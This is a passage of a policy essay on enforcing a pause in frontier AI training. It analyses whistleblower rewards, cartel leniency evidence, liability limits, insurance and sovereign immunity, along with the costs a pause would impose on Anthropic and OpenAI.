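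She also has to allow for the chance of getting nothing. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm, reports that the SEC's awards fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $60 million, shared by 48 people, in fiscal 2025. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from Whistleblower Network News, reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that payments had recovered to more than $88 million for 25 people by August, though those figures imply a higher average than in 2025 and seem to contradict the title. An engineer who gave herself an even chance of being paid would need the penalty, or her percentage of it, to double to keep the same expected award.

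South Korea's experience suggests that the size of the reward matters. According to Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, in 2002 the country began offering individuals up to about $20,000 for reporting cartels, and received no reports. After it raised the ceiling to about $100,000 in late 2003, it received five reports over the next year and a half. Five reports are thin evidence. Spagnolo thought that even the later ceiling of about $1 million was too low for people who risked being shut out of their industry.

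### The evidence from cartels

Officials told Spagnolo that the Justice Department received about one leniency application a year before the 1993 reform and up to three a month afterwards. More than half came before any investigation had begun. More confessions do not prove that there were fewer cartels, though, because nobody can count the ones that stay secret.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) models how cartels form and collapse, and applies the model to every cartel case the US Department of Justice brought between 1985 and 2005. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump as soon as it starts. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller found both patterns. Borrell notes a similar surge and gradual decline in most jurisdictions that adopted leniency.

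A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as Congress's tenfold increase in the maximum fine in 1990. The details of a programme also seem to matter. Sauvagnat cites a study by Steffen Brenner that found no clear deterrent effect from the European programme of 1996, which did not guarantee full amnesty or reserve it for the first informant. In the United States, companies came forward less and less in the years before a 2022 revision of the policy, according to JD Supra. There may have been fewer cartels, or the offer may have become less attractive.

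Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the researchers can see every cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play the role of companies, in pairs. Each player chose a price from 0 to 12. If the two competed, both would charge 3 and earn 100 points each, while a cartel that charged 9 earned each of them 180. A player who undercut that cartel by charging 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. Pairs that discussed prices counted as a cartel and, except under the first set of rules, faced a 10% chance in each round of being discovered and fined 200 points.

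| Rules | Pairs in a cartel, on average | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| No law against cartels | 96% | 4.92 |
| Fines | 58% | 5.35 |
| Fines, with leniency for a sole informant | 26% | 4.85 |
| Fines, with the partner's fine paid to a sole informant | 23% | 3.97 |

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price. Some players reported a partner who had undercut them, even though they also had to pay the full fine, and the threat of being reported discouraged undercutting in other cartels. Leniency further reduced the number of cartels by more than half. Rewards brought prices closest to the competitive level, and players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the round in which they formed. Many players had apparently joined only to report their partner and collect the reward.

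The players were competing for about €25 each, so the results are a better guide to how the incentives work than to how large they would be for a company. A follow-up, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), found that with leniency, a high fine deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of discovering one on their own, because the players mainly feared that their partners would report them.

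### A company that cheats alone

An AI company that secretly breaks a pause has no partner who might report it. In the cartel example above, removing the partner lowers the chance of exposure from 33% to 10%, and staying silent is then worth $20 million. Amnesty would still appeal to a company that had broken the rules by mistake or expected inspectors to find out soon, but it would do little to make a company confess if it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

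The fear of being second to report has to come from inside the company instead. A law could pay only the first employee to report, so that everyone who knew of the violation would worry about a colleague collecting the money. In the previous section's example, 20 employees knew and each had a 1% chance of reporting, so the chance of at least one report was 18%. If a reward raised each person's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one report would be about 81%, enough to deter a violation in the first section's example. Nobody knows whether any reward would have that effect.

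The company could also outbid the government. Sauvagnat mentions an argument by Cécile Aubert, Patrick Rey and William Kovacic that once informants can earn rewards, a company has to bribe its staff to stay silent. Matching a $3 million reward for 2,000 people would cost $6 billion, a large share of the $9.65 billion prize assumed earlier for breaking a pause. For 20 people it would cost only $60 million, so rewards would be much less effective if AI systems replaced most of the staff.

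Suppliers could also report violations. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, though it may not know what they are computing. But if the customer brings in $500 million of profit a year, a share of a state fine is worth little to the provider by comparison. A legal duty to report, with a heavy penalty for failing to do so, would work better because it raises E instead of R. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty covering foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. Such a duty would not reach a company like Google, which owns its data centres.

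Leniency would be effective again if companies needed accomplices to cheat. For example, a company that secretly bought chips through a reseller and ran them in another firm's building would depend on both to keep quiet. The government could promise immunity to whichever of the three confessed first.

### How leniency could break a secret pause

In the laboratory, betraying the agreement was useful because the agreement was the offence. In a joint pause, the agreement keeps everyone safe. But a court might treat a pause without legal approval as a cartel, and leniency could then reward the company that betrays it.

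Suppose four companies secretly agree to pause. One could resume training and report the pact on the same day, much as about 70% of the players who undercut a cartel under leniency also secretly reported it. The others might face prosecution while the first moved ahead. The company that reported would also owe less in civil suits, because a 2004 law limits what a successful leniency applicant owes private plaintiffs. In the earlier example, subscribers lose $240 million and can collect three times that amount. If the four companies had equal sales, the one with leniency would owe $60 million, its share of the actual loss. The other three would owe the remaining $660 million, or $220 million each.

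The company that proposed the pause would be in the worst position, because the amnesty rules exclude a cartel's clear leader or originator. Every company therefore has a reason to let another company propose a pause.

It is uncertain whether a pause would qualify for leniency. The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* describes a programme tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, and a halt to training does not exactly match any of these. A nervous company might still apply as a precaution, and so could its employees. Since July 2025 the department has also paid individuals for information about some antitrust crimes. The law firm Pillsbury warns in *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* that an employee's report can make the company lose its own chance of leniency. A pause required by statute carries none of this risk, because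 there is no secret agreement to report.

### Paying for reports about AI

The federal AI whistleblower bill offers no rewards, but existing programmes might cover some violations of a pause. If a company told investors that it had stopped training and then carried on in secret, the statement could be securities fraud. An SEC informant would receive between $10 million and $30 million from a $100 million penalty, well above what the engineer in the example needs.

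The False Claims Act might help when the government is reluctant to act. It lets individuals sue companies that defraud the federal government. Those individuals keep 15% to 30% of what they recover, and Spagnolo explains that they can continue alone if the Justice Department declines to join. If the government made a pause a condition of its AI contracts, an employee could sue a company that falsely certified compliance. The government could still ask the court to dismiss the case.

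The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines in export cases. Civil fines can reach twice the value of a sale, so a tip about $100 million of smuggled chips could earn $20 million to $60 million. That might persuade a clerk at a reseller in Singapore to report the hidden chips that a covert programme needs most.

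Critics usually object that rewards will lead people to invent violations. The SEC reduces this risk by paying only when a case succeeds, and courts can punish perjury. A pause is more vulnerable to false reports, because a rival might resume work before anyone had checked the claim. A report should therefore lead to an inspection before any other response. An employee might also encourage a violation in order to report it, much as some players formed cartels only to betray them. Rewards set as a percentage of the penalty can tempt informants to wait while the penalty grows, and during a pause even a few months' delay could be decisive. A reward that starts at a fixed sum and shrinks with each week of silence would avoid this.

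### Confession and defection between states

A government can pay informants in a rival state and offer them a new home, which removes part of C, although relatives left behind may still suffer. American law already does this on a small scale. A 1955 act offers up to $500,000 for information about nuclear weapons smuggled into the United States or illegally made there, and allows foreign informants to settle in the country. Asylum also gives people a reason to lie. Curveball was seeking asylum in Germany when he made up his claims.

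The closest equivalent to leniency for the state itself is relief in return for early confession. In Gan's example, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.26 on average. If new evidence raises that chance to 50%, cheating is worth −0.4, and a confession that restored the agreement in full would be better. But the offer also makes cheating less risky, since the country can confess when discovery looks likely.

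Libya followed roughly this course. It began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. In October the two countries had a ship carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and in December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Libya was still far from a bomb, so it gave up less than a country close to the self-improvement threshold would.

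South Africa had finished six nuclear bombs, but it dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993. Because the bombs were gone and building them had broken no treaty that South Africa belonged to, nobody could formally punish the country for what he revealed. The case shows that a state can disclose a secret arsenal after its interests have changed, but it is little evidence of whether an offer of relief would lead a state to admit a current violation.

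Both countries could hand over or destroy their equipment in front of inspectors. A state that confessed to secret AI training could delete the model, but it could not prove that no copy survived, and its researchers would keep what they had learned. The rival would therefore be asked to forgive a violation that still benefited the violator.

A prosecutor can promise amnesty because the same office decides whether to bring charges, but no treaty body has that control over punishment. In March 2004 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Libya had broken its obligations, praised its openness and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. The agency could not lift American sanctions or stop another state from imposing its own. A government also cannot easily bind its successors. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and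 restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

Libya's later history makes the offer harder to believe. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. NATO intervened because of his attacks on the uprising, not his old weapons programme, but North Korea said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming. If China considered confessing to a secret AI project, the relief would have to come mainly from the United States, the country with the most to gain from using the confession against China.

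## Limited liability and companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Fines, damages and informants' rewards all come out of the violator's money, so they cannot exceed what it has. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but courts normally cannot make them pay the company's debts. Someone who bought $10,000 of Anthropic shares would lose at most $10,000, even if the company owed its victims $100 billion.

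A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company has too little incentive to avoid causing harm. An owner with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything.

### How limited assets reduce care

Let H be the harm an accident would cause, A the company's assets, c what it spends on care, and r the chance of an accident, which falls as c rises. If the company must pay for any harm it causes, it chooses the level of care that minimises

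c + r × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society would want it to minimise c + r × H.

Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, and spending $0.5 billion on care would lower its probability from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, so care is worth twice what it costs. The company's own costs depend on its assets:

| Assets | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Choice |
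|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion + $0.5 billion = $0.9 billion | Skips care |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.1 billion | Takes care |
| $100 billion or more | $2 billion | $1 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.5 billion | Takes care |

The choice changes when the company's assets reach $50 billion. A poorer company may also launch products that it should abandon. With assets of $40 billion, it would gain from carelessly releasing a model that earned it $1.2 billion. It would pay only $0.8 billion on average for the harm, although the expected harm to others would be $2 billion.

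The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for applying this rule to frontier AI, comparing it to the way the law treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a company that took proper care owes nothing. Shavell found that negligence gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, a company with $40 billion would, under negligence, spend $0.5 billion on care to avoid an expected loss of $0.8 billion. Any company with more than $25 billion would also choose care.

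Negligence works this well only if courts can tell whether the company was careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model law, argues that victims cannot see the evidence they need about training and safety choices, because a few companies hold it. Shavell's model also treats care as effort rather than money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) examines what changes when care costs money, but in this example the strict-liability threshold would fall only from $50 billion to $49.5 billion.

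The same ceiling applies to a company that breaks a pause. If the prize were $100 billion and a court could take everything the violator owned, including the prize, deterring a company with $40 billion would require a 71% chance of detection, compared with 20% for a company with $400 billion.

### When care also costs the lead

In a race, a company that stops to test a model loses time as well as money. If the delay in the example cost the company another $0.2 billion by reducing its lead, it would need assets of $70 billion before care was worthwhile. If the delay cost $0.6 billion, no company, however rich, would take care, because the total cost of $1.1 billion would exceed the $1 billion that care can save.

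The lost lead is mostly a transfer to competitors, so society would still want the company to take care. Even a small transfer can be enough to deter the company from doing so. Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company, and $0.6 billion is 0.04% of that. Liability alone may therefore fail to make even a very rich company careful. A rule that imposed the same delay on every competitor would remove most of the extra cost.

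Liability also does not cover the harm a company does by making others hurry. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that when one company's actions lead others to move faster and take less care, courts could not fairly or practically hold the first company responsible for the resulting harm.

### Harms too large for any company

A company worth $1.5 trillion could in principle cover the $100 billion accident, but not one whose harm exceeded the company's worth. In Noema, Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, which puts the harm above $10 trillion. A company that lost everything would bear about 15% of that. If precautions cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point, they would save society about $100 billion in expected harm and the company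 at most $15 billion. Weil adds that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

The victims would probably receive much less than $1.5 trillion. An AI company's share price mostly reflects expected future profits, which could disappear the day after a disaster. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre, would also collect from those assets before the victims did.

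If an AI killed everyone, no court would be left to hold its developer liable. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Investors bought the shares anyway, perhaps because they think the danger is remote, and perhaps because they would lose everything in such a disaster whether or not they held the shares. The company's managers would die too, so they have a reason to be careful even without liability. But they may still go ahead if they believe that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first.

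### Paying for near misses

Weil's premise in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes for which no company could compensate the victims. He proposes collecting in advance through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that pointed to a larger danger, the developer would pay for that danger too. His aim, set out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

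Suppose a way of deploying AI agents creates a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If the same practice has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, the punitive damages for that accident would have to be $100 billion to match the expected harm. If that chance were only 1%, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which few companies could pay. Punitive damages therefore work best when minor accidents are much more common than catastrophes.

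Weil acknowledges that his scheme cannot handle dangers that may come without warning. He also accepts, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He proposes higher damages when the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger. A court would need good evidence about that connection, and so far there is little.

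US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a minor accident did $100 million of damage, a punitive award of $100 billion would be 1,000 times the compensation. Courts may consider the harm that could have followed, which helps Weil's argument, but they have not approved anything close to this ratio for a disaster that never happened.

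### Insurance, minimum assets and personal liability

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself fully. If the company with $40 billion bought $100 billion of cover, 60% of the premium would go toward harm that it would not otherwise have to pay for. A law could require it to buy the cover. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, described his proposal as combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

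The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can check how careful a company is. If the example's accident risks are annual, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover is $2 billion a year for a careless company and $1 billion for a careful one. If the insurer can check, care saves $1 billion and costs half that, so even the poorer company takes care. If the insurer cannot check, being careful does not lower the premium. The company with $60 billion, which would have taken care without insurance, would then stop doing so under compulsory cover. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same general conclusion.

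In Shavell's 1986 example, insurers can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but they may not know how well the utility trains its operators. Most AI safety work is more like the training, so insurers may not know how well a company does it. Embedded evaluators could inform insurers, but they would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's first report.

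Insurers may also be unable to pay. For an accident at a US nuclear plant, insurance and a common fund would cover about $16 billion, less than a sixth of the harm in the example. The Price-Anderson Act caps the operator's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what else to do.

A government could instead require minimum assets. In the example, $50 billion would be enough to make care worthwhile, even though it would not cover the harm. But Shavell points out that such a rule can exclude parties who ought to take part. In AI it would exclude nearly every newcomer, including careful ones, and strengthen the suspicion that safety rules protect the leaders. It would also not address the lost lead.

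Another response is to hold the people behind the company liable. From 1863 until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed US national bank could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of losing them. That doubled what they could lose if the bank failed, though liability on that scale would not come close to covering a catastrophe.

Managers cannot cover the cost of a disaster either. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former Tepco executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, then about $95 billion, over the Fukushima disaster, a sum no individual could have paid. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

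Prison can punish people regardless of their wealth, and it is now part of the American debate. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year sentence for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Punishing individuals could also silence the insiders who know most, because reporting a violation would expose their own part in it, so such a law would work better with amnesty for the first person to report.

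### Whether following safety rules should protect a company

In 2026 some politicians and companies wanted to reduce liability for AI disasters. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for accidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that a developer would have qualified if it published a safety plan and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would also have covered harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons made with the model's help.

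OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that the bill would give developers near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. A developer could skip a new safety protocol if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" from an earlier model, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

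According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability protection and had been silent on it. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, the audit and disclosure law that Governor JB Pritzker later signed.

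There is a serious argument for shielding AI companies from liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to keep its safety problems out of writing, and immunity could make it more open. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches already have liability waivers, and warns that lawsuits could halt the growth of the software industry.

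The model suggests that a liability shield would be harmless if it protected only a company that had spent the $0.5 billion on care. The shield would then have the same effect as a negligence rule, and the company with $40 billion would take care. If the law required only a published plan, a company that published one would owe nothing whether or not it was careful, so it would skip care whatever its assets. Legislators rarely know which precautions will matter for the next AI model, so a shield is riskier in AI than in an industry where the good precautions are well known.

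In March, the White House proposed a narrower protection for companies. Its policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). If states followed this recommendation, victims of an attack planned with an AI model would have to sue the attacker, who is even less likely than the developer to be able to pay.

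The Future of Life Institute's model law would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, void contracts that push the cost onto smaller companies, and let victims collect the full amount from any developer in the chain. That last rule helps when one developer cannot pay damages but another can. The institute warns that a single failure could cost more than any insurer could absorb, but the provisions it lists include no insurance or asset requirement.

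Amodei's position lies between these. He says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, but that they should pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, and in proportion to their fault. Both think that liability is not enough. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung likewise give lawsuits an "important, albeit subsidiary" role behind regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, because it makes developers bear risks that now fall on others. His reply holds for harms that bankrupt the developer only if punitive damages or insurance work as intended.

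Congress has not settled AI developers' liability. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring describe a Senate counterpart from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy that covers hacking by AI agents.

### States that nobody can sue

A large state could pay for much greater harm than any company, since it can tax its whole economy. But the people it harms in other countries can seldom make it pay. Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts generally do not hear cases against another without its consent. American law makes an exception for commercial activity, and Missouri used it to sue China over the hoarding of protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. A federal judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion in March 2025, after China declined to appear.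 China has rejected the judgment, so to collect the money Missouri has to look for Chinese property that immunity does not protect.

International law requires a state to repair the harm its wrongful acts cause, but payment depends largely on the state's willingness. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. After the Chernobyl accident spread contamination across Europe in 1986, no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union.

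Immunity also protects a government in its own courts, and it can extend to companies. The United States lets people sue it for some kinds of negligence, but not for policy choices. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over designs when the government had approved reasonably precise specifications. An AI company that moved its riskiest work into a secret government project might therefore owe its victims nothing, even if it could afford to pay.

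However, a state suffers from disasters on its own territory. In the example, where care halves the risk of a $100 billion accident, a state that ignored harm to foreigners would take care if more than half the harm fell on its own people. A worldwide catastrophe costing $10 trillion might cost the United States about $2.5 trillion if the losses followed its share of the world economy, which is more than Anthropic's value at its listing. A government may also take on its companies' losses, as Japan's did when it put ¥1 trillion into Tepco in 2012 and took control.

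On this measure, a large state is more exposed to its own disasters than a company like Anthropic, but exposure has not reliably made states careful. Most of Chernobyl's damage fell inside the Soviet Union, and Belarus alone later estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. Soviet officials knew of dangerous flaws in the reactor's design before the accident and did not tell the operators.

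### Leaders with little left to lose

A state's leaders make its decisions but bear only a small part of a national disaster. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (George Downs and David Rocke, 1994) examines how this affects war. A leader who expects to lose office if a war ends badly may prolong it in the hope of a lucky victory. If the gamble succeeds, the leader stays in power. If it fails, the public suffers from the extra fighting, while the leader loses only the office that would have been lost anyway. This limit on the leader's loss works like limited liability.

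A leader could make the same gamble with a secret AI programme. Suppose a president has a 20% chance of staying in power if her country keeps to a pause, because voters blame her for falling behind. A secret programme has a 30% chance of a success that keeps her in power and a 70% chance of a disaster that costs the country $1 trillion. She would gain by cheating, although the public's expected loss from the disaster is $700 billion. If keeping to the pause gave her a 60% chance of staying in power, she would not cheat.

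Losing office is much worse for some leaders than for others. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of moderately repressive regimes risk prison, exile or death whether they lose a war narrowly or disastrously, so they have more reason to keep gambling on victory. A secure dictator may expect to live with the results of a failed programme for decades, while an elected president may have left office before the results appear. But the dictator also has less to fear from the public if the programme harms people.

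An AI that escaped all control would threaten the leader as well as the public, so a leader who took that danger seriously would have a personal reason to stop. For smaller disasters, the rival state could offer a safe retirement abroad to a leader who admits to cheating, to make the end of a career less frightening. But a leader who could count on that offer would also have less to fear from starting a secret programme.

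## Investors, cash needs and government budgets

An AI company has to pay for its chips every month, but it may never have to pay compensation for a disaster. Companies order computing capacity long before they have the customers to pay for it, and investors cover the gap because they expect growth.

OpenAI has described a cycle in which more computing produces better models, better models sell more products, and the company reinvests the revenue, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. During a pause, the company keeps paying for computing but gets no better models.

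### Anthropic's path to the stock market

Anthropic's version of the cycle is easier to follow because the company had to publish a prospectus, the document that describes a business to investors before it sells shares to the public. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing and took in $4.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026 revenue rose to $16.3 billion, while computing cost about $9 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the increase to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers, and most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

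Ordering so far ahead is risky. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that a company that orders too little cannot serve its customers, while one that orders too much may go bankrupt, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* (2025).

Investors fund AI companies based on the models they expect them to build next. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the blogger itbb, points out that Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge that month. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show that investors asked for the change.

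On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders, and a private sale to large companies brought in another $26 billion. Valuations in the press ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because reports counted different shares. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the first-day closing price of $97.17, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised to staff. With those promised shares included, the offer price gives the commonly quoted $1.5 trillion.

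Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Investors were paying about 19 times annual sales on the narrower count, which makes sense only if they expect sales to keep growing fast.

Some of these investors also sell Anthropic its chips and data centre space. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft all bought shares in the private sale. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a computing-capacity milestone. A long pause could therefore delay financing as well as revenue.

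### Bills that arrive during a pause

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic's September draft prospectus included $518 billion of deals, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. Tom's Hardware counted about $800 billion in the October version, and *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) gives nearly $900 billion. The total rose partly because Anthropic signed more deals, and some counts include estimates and upper limits as well as firm promises.

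Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, or about one and a half times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The exit clauses it lists mostly apply when a supplier breaches the contract or delivers late, and none applies to a safety pause. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI, which Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would save about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion, but lose the chips it needed to resume.

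### OpenAI's smaller margin for error

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so most of its current figures come from unnamed sources and sometimes conflict. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the previous quarter. In October a source told Reuters that annualized revenue was $50 billion, which is plausible for a growing company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue. An Axios report from late September put it near $70 billion, which is much harder to reconcile with the third-quarter figure.

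In early November OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. It had hoped to raise $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives the hoped-for valuation as $1.5 trillion. The $11 billion would cover about three months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

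Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the money coming in. It differs from an operating loss because some costs take no cash. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion through 2029. That November, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but in February 2026 CNBC reported a target of roughly $600 billion by 2030. A projection that changes this much in a few months is a weak basis for predicting when OpenAI will run short of cash. But OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on the next group of investors, and is preparing to list its own shares as early as 2027. A pause just before that sale would be particularly expensive.

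### The cost of waiting six weeks or six months

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay costs. It rests on three assumptions:

- Half the computing that Anthropic uses for training, research and its own work stands idle during the delay. That work takes about 66% of its computing.
- The delayed model would have added $5.4 billion of revenue a quarter, as much as Anthropic gained between the second and third quarters. Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing.
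- Customers wait, so the company loses sales only for the length of the delay.

| Cost | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing at the second-quarter bill ($5.6 billion a quarter) | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Idle computing once the large contracts are running ($103 billion a year) | $3.9 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Postponed sales, after costs | $1.6 billion | $7.1 billion |
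| Total at the second-quarter bill | $2.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Total with the large contracts | $5.5 billion | $24.1 billion |

Anthropic can afford all of these delays. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has since raised about $105 billion for itself. A six-week delay would cost about 1% of the combined total if its bill stayed at the second-quarter level, and a six-month delay under the large contracts would cost about 10%.

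The idle-computing figures are probably too high for a short delay. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could sell some of the spare capacity. Its continuing smaller-scale research will also recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The sales figure may be too low, because some customers could leave for a rival with a better model. Permanently losing 5% of sales would cost $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter pace.

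A six-month pause costs more than twice as much once the large contracts are running. If a company promises now to stop near the self-improvement threshold, that promise will therefore become more expensive to keep. Longer notice periods or a right to suspend payments during a legally required pause would limit the increase, though suppliers would probably charge for them.

### Directors' duties and Anthropic's trust

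Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake, so a board can delay a product if it believes the delay serves the company in the long run. It has less freedom to put the public first. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled that the directors of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, could not run a for-profit company on a policy of not maximising its value to shareholders.

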